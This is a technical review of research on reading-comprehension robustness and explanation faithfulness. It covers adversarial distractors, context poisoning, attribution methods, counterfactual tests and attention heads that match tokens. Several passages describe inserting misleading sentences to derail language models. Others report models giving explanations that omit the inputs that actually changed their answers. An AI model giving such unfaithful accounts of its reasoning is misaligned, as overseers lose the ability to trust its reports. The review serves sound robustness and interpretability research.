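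After training on a mixture with one fifth AddSent examples, ELECTRA-base scored 88.4% on AddSent and 90.0% on ordinary questions. These scores may not mean the problem is solved, because ELECTRA-small, after the same training, scored higher on AddSent (66.6%) than on ordinary passages (62.9%). A model that does better with a misleading sentence than without one has probably learned what AddSent passages look like, which was also the suspicion in 2017.

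### Distractors and current language models

Larger generative models resisted distractors better, though not completely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported substantially lower scores on adversarial question answering, including Jia and Liang's examples, than on ordinary SQuAD. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added fake paragraphs to multi-step questions. GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two such paragraphs, and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four.

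In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They compared a random document with a distractor that a language model wrote to resemble the question. The scores below are for two datasets that require combining several pieces of information.

| Model | MultihopRAG: no distractor | Random | Resembling | MuSiQue: no distractor | Random | Resembling |
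|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |

Gemini's results look like the 2017 failure on a larger scale, but on MultihopRAG, DeepSeek-R1's score fell more with a random document than with one resembling the question, so resemblance is not the only cause of errors. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped with the task, which is a weaker condition than AddSent's rule that distractors must not contradict the answer. Some models may therefore have relied on a false statement, which is a different failure from word matching.

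*MisleadQA*, by Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), separates the two failings. One of its 959 multiple-choice questions is about California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. One misleading sentence correctly gives the wage for 2016, and another falsely gives that wage as the one for 2015. Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and counted only questions that a model could answer without any context.

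On its own, the true sentence about the wrong year, place or entity led the models to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, and in 73.6% when it was about a different entity with the same name. When the right sentence was also present, the true but irrelevant one misled the models in only 0.9% of cases. The false sentence still misled them in 21.0% of cases, and in 38.1% when it came first.

The 0.9% figure is encouraging, but a pure word matcher would do well here too, because the right sentence, unlike the irrelevant one, contains the exact year in the question. The false sentence differs from the right one only in the answer, so a word matcher would score the two equally and might well choose between them by their order. AddSent is often harder for a word matcher, because its distractor may share more words with the question than the true source does.

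When Wang and colleagues asked separately whether the irrelevant sentence applied to the question, the models correctly answered no in only 62.4% of cases. In those cases, the sentence alone still led them to the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. A model that can recognise a mismatch evidently does not always use this ability when it answers.

The way other records resemble the target also matters. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) hid one record among 300. Claude Sonnet 4 found the answer every time among unrelated records, but only 88.9% of the time among records with the same format about other people. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 100% to 96.7%. Records about people with the same surname barely affected either model (100% and 98.3%), so overlap in names alone does not explain the errors.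 Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and it could plausibly be between 3 and 22 points.

A few distractors can do most of the damage. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, filled long prompts with passages and varied the share $p$ that BM25, a word-based search method, had retrieved for the question. None of these passages contained the answer. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, one model suffered 58% of its total loss in accuracy when $p$ rose from 0 to 10%. Gao and colleagues explain this by the share of attention that the right passage receives:

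$$\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1+(1-p)\,a+p\,b+c}.$$

Here $a$ is the pull of the distractors, relative to the right passage, if none of them resembled the question, $b$ is their relative pull if all of them did, and $c$ is the relative pull of the rest of the prompt. If $a=2$, $b=80$ and $c=0$, the right passage gets 33% of the attention at $p=0$, 9% at $p=0.1$ and 1% at $p=1$, so making the first tenth of the distractors resemble the question causes three quarters of the loss. The formula fits the shape of the results, but it does not establish that lost attention caused the errors, because an attention weight does not measure how much a passage contributes to the answer.

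These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better. A later section covers the separate question of how much language models rely on wording when they search long documents.

### What a careful reader would use

Distractors can expose a shortcut, but they do not show whether an explanation would have revealed it. Ray Choudhury and colleagues compared evidence from distractors with evidence from explanations. By their definition, a model is as competent as a person at a task if it performs the task correctly, relies mainly on information a competent reader would find relevant, and continues to do so when the text changes in ways that would not trouble people. Because this standard applies to models rather than explanations, it does not break Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against judging faithfulness by human labels.

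They listed the expected steps for answering two kinds of question. One comparison question asks which film came out earlier, *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu*. A reader has to recognize that it asks for the smaller of two dates, find the titles and their dates in the passage (2003 and 1932), and compare the dates. A coreference question depends on knowing what an expression refers to. To answer "Who was born in Hawaii?" from "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the US. He was born in Hawaii", a reader finds "Hawaii" and then connects "he" with Obama.

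Word matching is a legitimate part of both careful reading and the shortcut. The two differ in what the model does after it finds the match. The researchers tested only the final step, partly because most names have the same form in the question and the passage.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and four sizes of BERT. The coreference questions came from Quoref. The comparison questions came from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, with the passages cut down to the supporting facts.

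The researchers then made counterfactuals, altered versions with a different correct answer. For comparison questions, they swapped the comparing word, for instance "earlier" for "later". For coreference questions, they added a sentence by hand to each of 100 passages. In one passage, the composer Górecki says he had an aunt in Auschwitz, and the question asks for the last name of the person who had this aunt. In the altered version, that person is a nephew named Mike Wazowski.

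A further test used comparison words that did not occur in training, such as "more junior" or "longer ago". The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Coreference: original | Coreference: altered | Comparison: original | Comparison: opposite word | Comparison: unfamiliar word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 92.0 | 70.7 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT, large | 86.2 | 50.8 | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
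| BERT, base | 82.5 | 39.2 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 |
| BERT, medium | 74.0 | 35.8 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 |
| BERT, small | 67.2 | 29.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 |

Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that all but the smallest model follow the expected steps for comparison but not for coreference. This contrast is less clear than it seems because the two tests also change the input in different ways. The comparison test replaces one word of the question with another that appeared in the models' training data, while the coreference test adds new text to the passage.

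The coreference failures also do not show that the models matched words. In the Wazowski example, the new answer is right next to "aunt" and "Auschwitz", so a model that picked the name closest to the shared words would have passed. Some other shortcut, such as choosing the most prominent name in the passage, would explain the failure better.

The unfamiliar words lowered the scores of four models by 22 to 34 points. Since each question offers two candidates, BERT-base's 58.1 is little better than chance. The researchers infer that the models had learned particular words and not the general idea of comparison. They may be right, but their list of supposed opposites replaces both "first" and "earlier" with "less recently" in some questions, which seems to keep the meaning. If so, some of the answers marked wrong were correct. BERT-small even did better with unfamiliar words than with familiar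 opposites. Giving the models full paragraphs made little difference.

BERT-small seems to have used a simpler rule. It got 87% of the original questions containing "earlier", "first" or "older" exactly right, but only 28% of the others. A model that always chose the earlier or older item would show an extreme version of this pattern.

### When saliency scores miss a decisive word

The researchers also computed saliency scores, which estimate how important each token was to the model's prediction of where the answer starts. They used integrated gradients and occlusion, which masks a token and measures the change in the score for the answer's start. For comparison questions, the comparing word had to score significantly higher than the question's other words, excluding verbs and the items compared. For coreference questions, the expressions referring to the answer had to score higher than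 the rest of the passage, excluding words that also occurred in the question. The coreference scores therefore cannot show whether a model relied on shared words.

The table gives the percentage of cases that met this condition. These must be percentages of the questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, since some are higher than the model's success rate.

| Model | Coreference: integrated gradients | Coreference: occlusion | Comparison: integrated gradients | Comparison: occlusion |
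|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 33.3 | 69.7 | 33.8 | 67.0 |
| BERT, large | 12.5 | 58.3 | 34.1 | 65.9 |
| BERT, base | 21.4 | 42.9 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| BERT, medium | 81.8 | 36.4 | 82.2 | 42.0 |
| BERT, small | 83.3 | 33.3 | 86.3 | 16.3 |

The smaller models seem to rely on the right words more often when measured with integrated gradients, but the larger ones do when measured with occlusion. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may be unfaithful, or that relying heavily on common comparing words may itself be a fault. The coreference figures are too weak to settle this, because BERT-small answered at most 29 of the 100 altered questions correctly.

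The comparison figures give firmer evidence that an explanation can overlook a word that decided the answer. In every case counted there, changing only the comparing word changed the model's answer. Yet integrated gradients failed to single out that word in about two thirds of RoBERTa's cases, and occlusion missed it in five sixths of BERT-small's, though the condition is strict. Occlusion may have failed with BERT-small because the model chooses the earlier film by default, so masking "earlier" changes little.

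### Right words and odd words

Ramnath and colleagues applied the same procedure to DCN, a 2016 model that compares question and passage more directly than BERT does. On average, they had to blank out 21.5% of a passage's words before DCN's answer became wrong, compared with 7.2% for BERT. Not counting the answer itself, DCN's rationales contained 14.4% of the words that people had marked as important, and BERT's contained 5.1%. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that DCN's simpler comparison explains this difference. But DCN's rationales were also three times as long, and people had marked almost the same share of the words in each model's rationales (22.7% and 22.8%).

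One question asks what colour pants the Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50. The passage says that they chose "white jerseys with matching white pants", and both models answered "white". Ramnath and colleagues report that DCN focused on "white jerseys", and conclude that its reasoning was not entirely correct. BERT's rationale was only the word "pants", in both places where it occurs, which they consider uninformative. But it is more informative than the "Nobel Prize" rationale, because "white" was still in the passage when BERT's answer became wrong, so BERT apparently did more than pick the only colour available.

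The highlight on "white jerseys" may accurately show how DCN arrived at "white", even though it looks like a bad explanation. A highlight on "white pants" would look better but be less faithful if DCN had used the jerseys. Even a faithful highlight on the right words can mislead readers if it shows that the model used "pants" to find the sentence and they assume that the model also checked which garment the colour belonged to.

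Language models that name their own evidence raise a similar problem. *SCOP* (2025) found that these models sometimes answer correctly but identify the wrong supporting sentences. GPT-4o did this over seven times as often on questions that required inference as on questions that only required finding a fact. *SCOP* attributes this to shortcuts, but naming evidence is a separate task from answering, so a model might use the right sentences and still name the wrong ones.

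A direct test for the Broncos question would be to make the pants blue and leave the jerseys white. If DCN still answered "white", the odd highlight would have been a better guide to its behaviour than the sensible one.

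## Do explanations predict what happens when the facts change?

Changing the pants to blue would test one highlight on one question. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, ran such tests on 376 questions and measured how well different explanations predicted the outcome. They reason that someone who sees a word marked as important will expect that changing it might change the answer.

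Ye and colleagues open with a yes/no question from HotpotQA about whether two films are both documentaries. A RoBERTa model correctly answered yes. Integrated gradients and a newer method, DiffMask, both gave high scores to the word "documentary" in the description of each film, so it looked as if the model had compared the two descriptions. The researchers then replaced "documentary" with "romance" in one description, in the other, and in both. The correct answer to all three versions was no, but the model still answered yes.

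Ye and colleagues' own method, which scores pairs of tokens, gave most of the credit to links with words in the question and little to "documentary". This explanation was a better guide to what the model would do, though it looked worse. One of the films is about smoking, and Ye and colleagues admit that a romance about smoking is unlikely. Still, the altered passages read normally, unlike passages with words missing.

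### Turning a highlight into a prediction

The test has four steps:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, such as "it compares the types of the two films".
2. Write realistic altered versions of the passage and run the model on them. Label the set $z=1$ if the results fit the hypothesis and $z=0$ if they don't. The film example gets $z=0$.
3. Compute a score $f$ from the explanation of the original passage alone.
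4. Predict $z=1$ if $f$ is above a threshold, and compare the prediction with the actual label.

Simulation accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Ye and colleagues also report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen set with $z=1$ has a higher score than one with $z=0$. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, and guessing gives 50%.

For yes/no questions, $f$ measures the importance of the set $P$ of words to be changed, here the two occurrences of "documentary". If a method gives each token $i$ a score $s_i$, or each pair of tokens a score $s_{ij}$, then

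$$f_{\text{token}} = \sum_{i\in P} s_i, \qquad f_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{i\in P \,\text{or}\, j\in P} s_{ij}.$$

The label requires less than the hypothesis. Ye and colleagues set $z=1$ if the model's answer changed at least once in the set. A model that answered yes whenever "documentary" occurred anywhere in the passage would change its answer only when both words were replaced. It would be labeled as comparing the films even though it never did. The label therefore shows whether the words matter to the answer, but not how the model uses them.

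### Methods that score single tokens

LIME and SHAP fit a linear model to the effects of random deletions, as *ContextCite* does, but they score tokens instead of sentences. If $v$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens remain, and $F(x_v)$ is the model's output for that version, they choose the token scores $\phi$ that minimise

$$\sum_v \pi(v)\,\big(F(x_v) - \phi\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

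The two methods differ in the weights $\pi(v)$. LIME sets them by a rule of thumb, while SHAP chooses them so that the scores approximate Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A token's Shapley value is the change in the output when the token is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the tokens. In the earlier example of two sentences that state the same fact, each sentence would get a score of 0.4, the same as from the fitted line.

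DiffMask comes from De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*. It trains a small network to read the model's hidden states and decide which input tokens the model can do without. A gate $g_i$ keeps token $i$ or replaces its vector with a learned blank $b$:

$$\hat x_i = g_i\,x_i + (1-g_i)\,b .$$

Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original.

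De Cao and colleagues wanted to avoid hindsight bias, their term for assuming that a model ignored a token because the token can be removed without changing the answer. In one experiment, a small network determined whether a sequence contained more 8s than 1s. A search for the shortest input that gave the same answer left a single 8, although the network must have counted all the 8s and 1s. DiffMask attributed the answer equally to all of these digits once it could use the hidden states the network had computed after reading the query.

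### Scoring links between tokens

Archipelago, one of the pairwise methods in the comparison, looks for groups of tokens whose combined effect goes beyond the sum of the tokens' separate effects. It measures a group's contribution by masking all the other tokens. Ye and colleagues point out that this can leave a question-answering model with nonsensical input.

Attention attribution avoids deleting words. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied integrated gradients to the attention weights instead of the words. They treat the model's output $F$ as a function of its attention weights $A$ and scale these up from a baseline of zero:

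$$\mathrm{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A}\,d\alpha .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each weight is multiplied by its own integral. Hao and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. A link scores highly only if it has a sizeable weight and the output is sensitive to that weight. In their example, attention to the separator token was high, but its attribution was small.

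They also used the scores to find weaknesses in BERT models for classification. For the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they inserted a high-scoring pair of words, "with" and "math", into other examples. Accuracy on examples where one sentence does follow from the other fell from 82.9% to 0.8%. A high-scoring link can therefore point to words that strongly affect the model, even when they have little to do with the task.

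Hao and colleagues explain the formula for a single layer. Ye and colleagues describe the method as scaling the weights of all layers at once, and they see a problem with this. Normally, the weights in a later layer depend on what earlier layers have done. Setting them all by hand breaks that connection and can distort the scores of earlier links. Their layer-wise version scales only the weights $A_i$ of layer $i$ and lets the model compute the other layers' weights as usual:

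$$\mathrm{Attr}(A_i) = A_i \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{/i}(\alpha A_i)}{\partial A_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $F_{/i}$ is the output when only layer $i$ is altered. Both versions then sum each token pair's scores over all heads and layers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a link in layer 1 has a weight of 0.8 and affects the answer only through a link in layer 2, whose weight always equals the first link's. The answer's score equals the layer-2 weight, so it is also 0.8. If we scale both layers by hand, changes in layer 1 no longer reach layer 2, so the layer-1 link has zero gradient and gets zero attribution, although the answer depends on it completely. If we scale only layer 1, the layer-2 weight changes with it, the gradient is 1 all along the path, and the layer-1 link gets an attribution of 0.8.

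In this example, the layer-wise version also gives 0.8 to the link in layer 2, so adding up the layers counts the same effect twice. As with raw attention, a strong link in a late layer may not concern the two words it connects.

### Three kinds of question

For the yes/no test, Ye and colleagues looked through 61 HotpotQA questions and skipped 11, such as those where the passage did not state the property in words. For each of the remaining 50, they wrote a set of four versions like those in the film example. The model's answer changed at least once in 52% of the sets.

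The second test used 50 "bridge" questions, each about a person or thing that it describes but doesn't name. One was about the government position held by a woman identified only by a further clause. The strongest link in the layer-wise explanation connected "what government position" with "United States Ambassador", the correct answer, so the model seemed to ignore the clause. When the researchers added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, the model answered "United States secretary", as expected if it was using the shortcut that the token match had suggested.

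Two of the researchers each wrote one such misleading sentence for every bridge question, and these sentences changed 56% of the answers. The score $f$ was the share of the question's total importance on its main part, which excludes the identifying clause. In this test $z=1$ means that the model kept its answer, so a high score predicts failure ($z=0$).

The third test used 276 SQuAD questions with AddSent distractors, and $z=1$ meant that the model resisted all of a question's distractors. The score was the importance of the names and numbers in the question. A model that relies on these should resist distractors, since they are about something else. The table gives simulation accuracy, with the AUC in brackets, both in percent.

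| Method | Yes/no | Bridge | SQuAD with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence | 64.0 (49.8) | 66.0 (65.9) | 58.3 (57.8) |
| LIME | 72.0 (73.6) | 74.0 (71.4) | 67.7 (68.3) |
| SHAP | 72.0 (70.5) | 76.0 (75.0) | 65.9 (68.3) |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 (75.2) | 72.0 (77.9) | 61.6 (61.1) |
| DiffMask | 66.0 (60.2) | 68.0 (62.3) | 57.6 (53.6) |
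| Archipelago | 56.0 (53.2) | 62.0 (57.5) | 58.6 (56.2) |
| Attention attribution | 66.0 (63.6) | 72.0 (79.1) | 69.4 (72.5) |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84.0 (87.9) | 78.0 (81.7) | 70.0 (72.1) |

The layer-wise method was clearly better only on the yes/no test, where it got 42 of 50 sets right, compared with 36 for the best token methods. On bridge questions it beat SHAP by one question. On SQuAD it beat the token methods by a few points but did no better than ordinary attention attribution.

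DiffMask did poorly on yes/no questions because it gave high scores to many tokens. It is designed to decide which tokens must stay, not to rank them by importance. De Cao and colleagues had found that it recovered the known answer almost perfectly in the digit task, a small controlled test, but that success did not carry over to yes/no questions.

The accuracies are inflated because Ye and colleagues chose the threshold for each method that gave the best result on the same questions. The model's confidence has an AUC of 49.8% on yes/no questions, which is no better than guessing, yet it reaches 64% accuracy with a threshold chosen this way. Random scores would reach about 58% on average on yes/no questions and about 60% on bridge questions. These are fairer baselines than 52% and 56%, and Archipelago performs at roughly chance level against them. The layer-wise method's lead on yes/no questions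 doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, since its AUC is also much higher. But with only 50 sets, an accuracy of 84% is compatible with a true value from about 71% to 92%.

Ye and colleagues conclude that pairwise explanations suit reading comprehension better than token scores. Their results are weaker evidence for this than they suggest. Archipelago is also pairwise, and it came last in two of the three tests. On yes/no questions, the score for pairwise methods adds up every link that touches a changed word, which turns the pairs back into an importance score for single words. The test doesn't measure whether a particular link, such as the one between the two occurrences of "documentary", predicts anything. It does show that layer-wise attention attribution was a better way of measuring how much those words mattered to this RoBERTa model.

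The researchers also changed the order of the paragraphs, which often changed the answer. They believe that current attribution methods cannot reveal this effect. A method that divides credit among words cannot assign credit to how early a word appears in the text.

### Natural edits on generative models

Later studies applied this kind of test to generative models, but most used other tasks or changed the input in other ways. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used a second language model to rewrite the words that an attribution method ranked highest, starting with the top 10% and stopping at 50%. The more faithful the method, the fewer words the second model should need to rewrite to change the predicted label. They tested Gemma-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on classification.

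On short film reviews, with one of three editors and a fine-tuned Gemma, an average of 33.5% of the tokens had to be rewritten when they were ranked by gradient size, compared with 44.6% when they were ranked at random. SHAP (44.1%) and integrated gradients (45.7%) did about as well as random ranking, though integrated gradients was run with only five steps, which may have held it back. With an instruction-tuned Gemma, no method got below 40.8%, and on news topics none consistently beat random ranking.

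The same study gives a good reason to prefer natural edits. For the instruction-following model, masking the chosen words made more than 93% of the reviews look unlike ordinary text, as measured by the probability the model assigned them. The editors' rewrites did this in 1% to 11% of cases. The fine-tuned model was hardly sensitive to whether words were masked or rewritten, so a deletion test that works on a fine-tuned classifier may fail on a general-purpose model.

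Newer methods for finding interactions nevertheless use masking again. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) searches for interactions within small groups of words or sentences. On HotpotQA and DROP, a dataset that requires counting and arithmetic, it predicted the effect of random masks on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. In one HotpotQA context with 128 sentences, the top group of three contained exactly the supporting facts that annotators had marked.

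This tests links more directly than adding them up for each word, but it shows how the model reacts to missing words, not to a changed fact. It also needs roughly 27,000 runs of the model for a context of this length, by the formula in the paper. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports equally faithful results with about a tenth as many runs.

Masking has also helped explain errors. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 language model failures and ranked the input tokens by how much they favoured the wrong output over an alternative. With AttnLRP, which passes credit back from the output through the layers, masking an average of 1.7 tokens was enough to move the model away from its error.

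### Can someone else predict the model's answers?

Ye and colleagues used a threshold to turn explanations into predictions. In more recent studies, a second language model reads the explanation and predicts what the first will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used this method on 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0. They gave GPT-5-mini the passage, a model's answer to one question and an explanation of that answer, then asked it to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage.

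For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, naming the most important token changed the share of exactly correct predictions by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points, even though the method that chose the token measures the effects of altering the input. Naming the most important sentence added 9.9 to 16.9 points. The reasoning that a model wrote before answering added 18.4 to 24.0 points, but a justification written afterwards added only 2.8 to 4.5.

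The larger gains are harder to interpret. In this experiment the question changes but the facts stay the same, so it does not test whether the named sentence caused the first answer. Much of the benefit of written reasoning also comes from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. When Hong and Roth trained a small model to imitate the larger ones, written reasoning was the only kind of explanation that helped consistently.

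*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original procedure. It used an AI agent to search ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour and test possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", leaving the arithmetic unchanged, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses.

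A second agent had to predict which edits would change the behaviour, without running them. An edit counted as effective if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed it by at most 15 points. Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictor three tools that describe a model's internal activations in words or as lists of features. The predictor did no better with any of these tools than by reading the conversation alone. This was true for both target models and for predictors from three companies.

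These tools fail in a similar way to token-matching explanations, although they don't produce token matches. Their output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question. For one of the tools, the output included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the effective edits. The predictor had to guess the connection, as does a reader who sees two highlighted occurrences of "documentary".

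### Asking the model what it used

Researchers can also alter a language model's input to test the reasons it gives for its answers. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted single words into classification problems and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the words that had changed its answer. In one problem, a man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building. Describing the building as "greyish" made a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters conclude that the man was outdoors, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping. Across 75 models, larger and more capable ones gave more faithful explanations.

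Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that a model's explanations helped people predict its news summaries on altered inputs, but were much less useful for predicting its medical suggestions. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested models on deciding whether two records describe the same thing. The words the models listed as important overlapped only weakly with the changes they predicted would reverse their decisions. The overlap was greater for Claude 4.6 than for ChatGPT-5 or Llama 3.1.

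*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify which information supplied with a question they relied on. Information counted as influential if the model gave the answer it supported when the information was present, but at most once in four attempts when it was removed. Eleven leading models had to end their answers by naming what they had relied on. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for influential and non-influential information, was 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Most models rarely reported that a user's suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of such cases, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

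Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller open models on the models' own answers, corrected to state whether removing the information would have changed the answer. This raised balanced accuracy considerably, to between 0.85 and 0.90. The training data covered retrieved passages as well as suggestions. This breadth mattered because training on suggestions alone made the models worse at judging other kinds of information.

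They also tried crediting the suggestion whenever the answer agreed with it, a rule that uses no information about the model. This scored 0.76 to 0.89, mainly because models seldom give the suggested wrong answer on their own. But the rule treats all agreeing answers the same, so it cannot separate those that needed the suggestion from those the model would have given anyway. The trained models separated the two better than chance, though one still misclassified 339 of 2,121 responses, mostly by confusing agreement with dependence.

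## Do current language models find evidence by matching words?

Language models are poor at identifying what they relied on, so researchers also look inside them for the attention heads that retrieve evidence from the context. Several studies have found heads that seem to do this by matching tokens. If these findings are right, a link between a question word and a passage word can reflect a real mechanism in the model, at least when the question and its evidence share words.

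### Duplicate-token, induction and retrieval heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. At the second "John", some attention heads, which the researchers call duplicate-token heads, attend mainly to the first "John" and pass on the information that this name has occurred before. Other heads then turn attention away from "John", and the heads that copy a name into the output copy "Mary".

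The model uses the match between the two mentions of "John" to rule John out as the answer, so someone who assumed the answer came from the matching words would pick the wrong name.

An induction head attends to the token that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current token. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", which followed the first "cat", and makes "sat" more likely as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the vector of the next token, so the vector of "sat" records that "cat" came before it. The later head can then find a token that followed "cat".

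Olsson and colleagues identify these heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, where only the repetition makes the next token predictable. They suggest that the same heads also match words that are similar but not identical. Most of their evidence that these heads matter in large models was correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later switched off all induction heads in three models that were predicting artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

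Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy from the context while the model writes its answer. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text, for example one recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco, and then asked about it. Suppose the model has written "eat a" and is about to write "sandwich". A head counts as copying if its highest attention weight at that moment is on "sandwich" in the hidden sentence. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copied, the head's retrieval score is

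$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads qualified. Masking the top 50 brought every model's score on the hidden-sentence test below 50%, while masking random heads lowered it much less. In a more realistic test, where Mistral-7B answered questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 by up to 23.1%, and masking other heads made no significant difference.

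These definitions overlap, since an induction head would also attend to "sandwich" after "eat a". But a retrieval head links the answer to its source, whereas a token-matching explanation links the question to the context, so a high retrieval score does not show how the model found the source sentence.

### Sixteen heads that look up the question's words

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, selected attention heads by where the question's tokens attend, which is closer to what a token-matching explanation shows. They wanted to use a model's own heads to pick out 2,048 tokens of a long document for the model to reread before answering.

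To find suitable heads in Llama-3.1-8B, they used 80 questions about texts of 16,000 tokens. Some asked for planted facts, and others came from SQuAD and HotpotQA. The model processed the text in chunks and the question separately, so neither could influence the other's hidden states. The researchers also left out the position information that normally enters the attention weights. If $A$ is the set of answer tokens in the text and $\alpha_{jt}$ the attention weight from question token $j$ to text token $t$, a head's score for a question $Q$ is

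$$m = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j \in Q}\ \sum_{t \in A} \alpha_{jt}.$$

If one of ten question tokens puts 30% of its attention on the answer and the others put none there, the head scores 0.03. Ma and colleagues averaged these scores over questions and task types and kept the 16 highest-scoring of the model's 1,024 heads.

This procedure favors heads that attend to answers, whether or not any words match, so the 16 heads might not have been matching tokens. Two tests indicate that they do. The first used repeated random sequences and measured how much attention each token in the second copy gave to the token that followed its match in the first. This induction score averaged 0.195 for the 16 heads and 0.023 for the others. The second test used real questions. When a question word also occurred in the text, the 16 heads gave 8.99% of that word's attention to the tokens right after its matches,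 compared with 0.38% for the other heads and about 0.05% by chance.

The contrast is large, but about 91% of the attention went elsewhere. The tasks may also have favoured heads of this kind, because questions about planted facts and SQuAD passages usually share words with their evidence.

Qwen2.5-7B matches words differently. Its 16 best heads gave 7.01% of a matched word's attention to the matching word itself, compared with 0.31% for its other heads, and hardly any extra attention to the token that follows. They behave like duplicate-token heads, while those of Llama and Mistral behave like induction heads. If a passage says "Ireland uses detention", both kinds of head would look up "Ireland" from the question, but their attention maps would look different. The Llama head would link "Ireland" to "uses", which looks meaningless, while the Qwen head would link it to "Ireland" in the passage,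 which looks like a perfect explanation.

Ma and colleagues then tested whether the models need these heads when given the question and the whole text together, as in normal use. They set the heads' outputs to zero at every position and asked 160 questions about texts of 32,000 tokens. For comparison, they masked random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Model and number of heads masked | No masking | Selected heads masked | Random heads masked: median (range) | Random sets that did at least as much harm |
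|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 (52.6–85.5) | 3 of 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 (37.8–70.7) | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 (52.8–71.2) | 0 of 23 |

Masking an arbitrary set of 16 heads usually does little harm, so the drop to 54.4 is good evidence that Llama depends on the selected ones. But a map of these 16 heads would leave out at least one other head on which the answers depend heavily. The five most harmful random sets each contained one of two heads in layer 8. Masking one of these alone lowered the score by 16.9 points, and masking the other lowered it by 10.3, though the second result was not statistically significant. When these two heads were left unmasked, masking the rest of each set left the score at 69.0 or higher.

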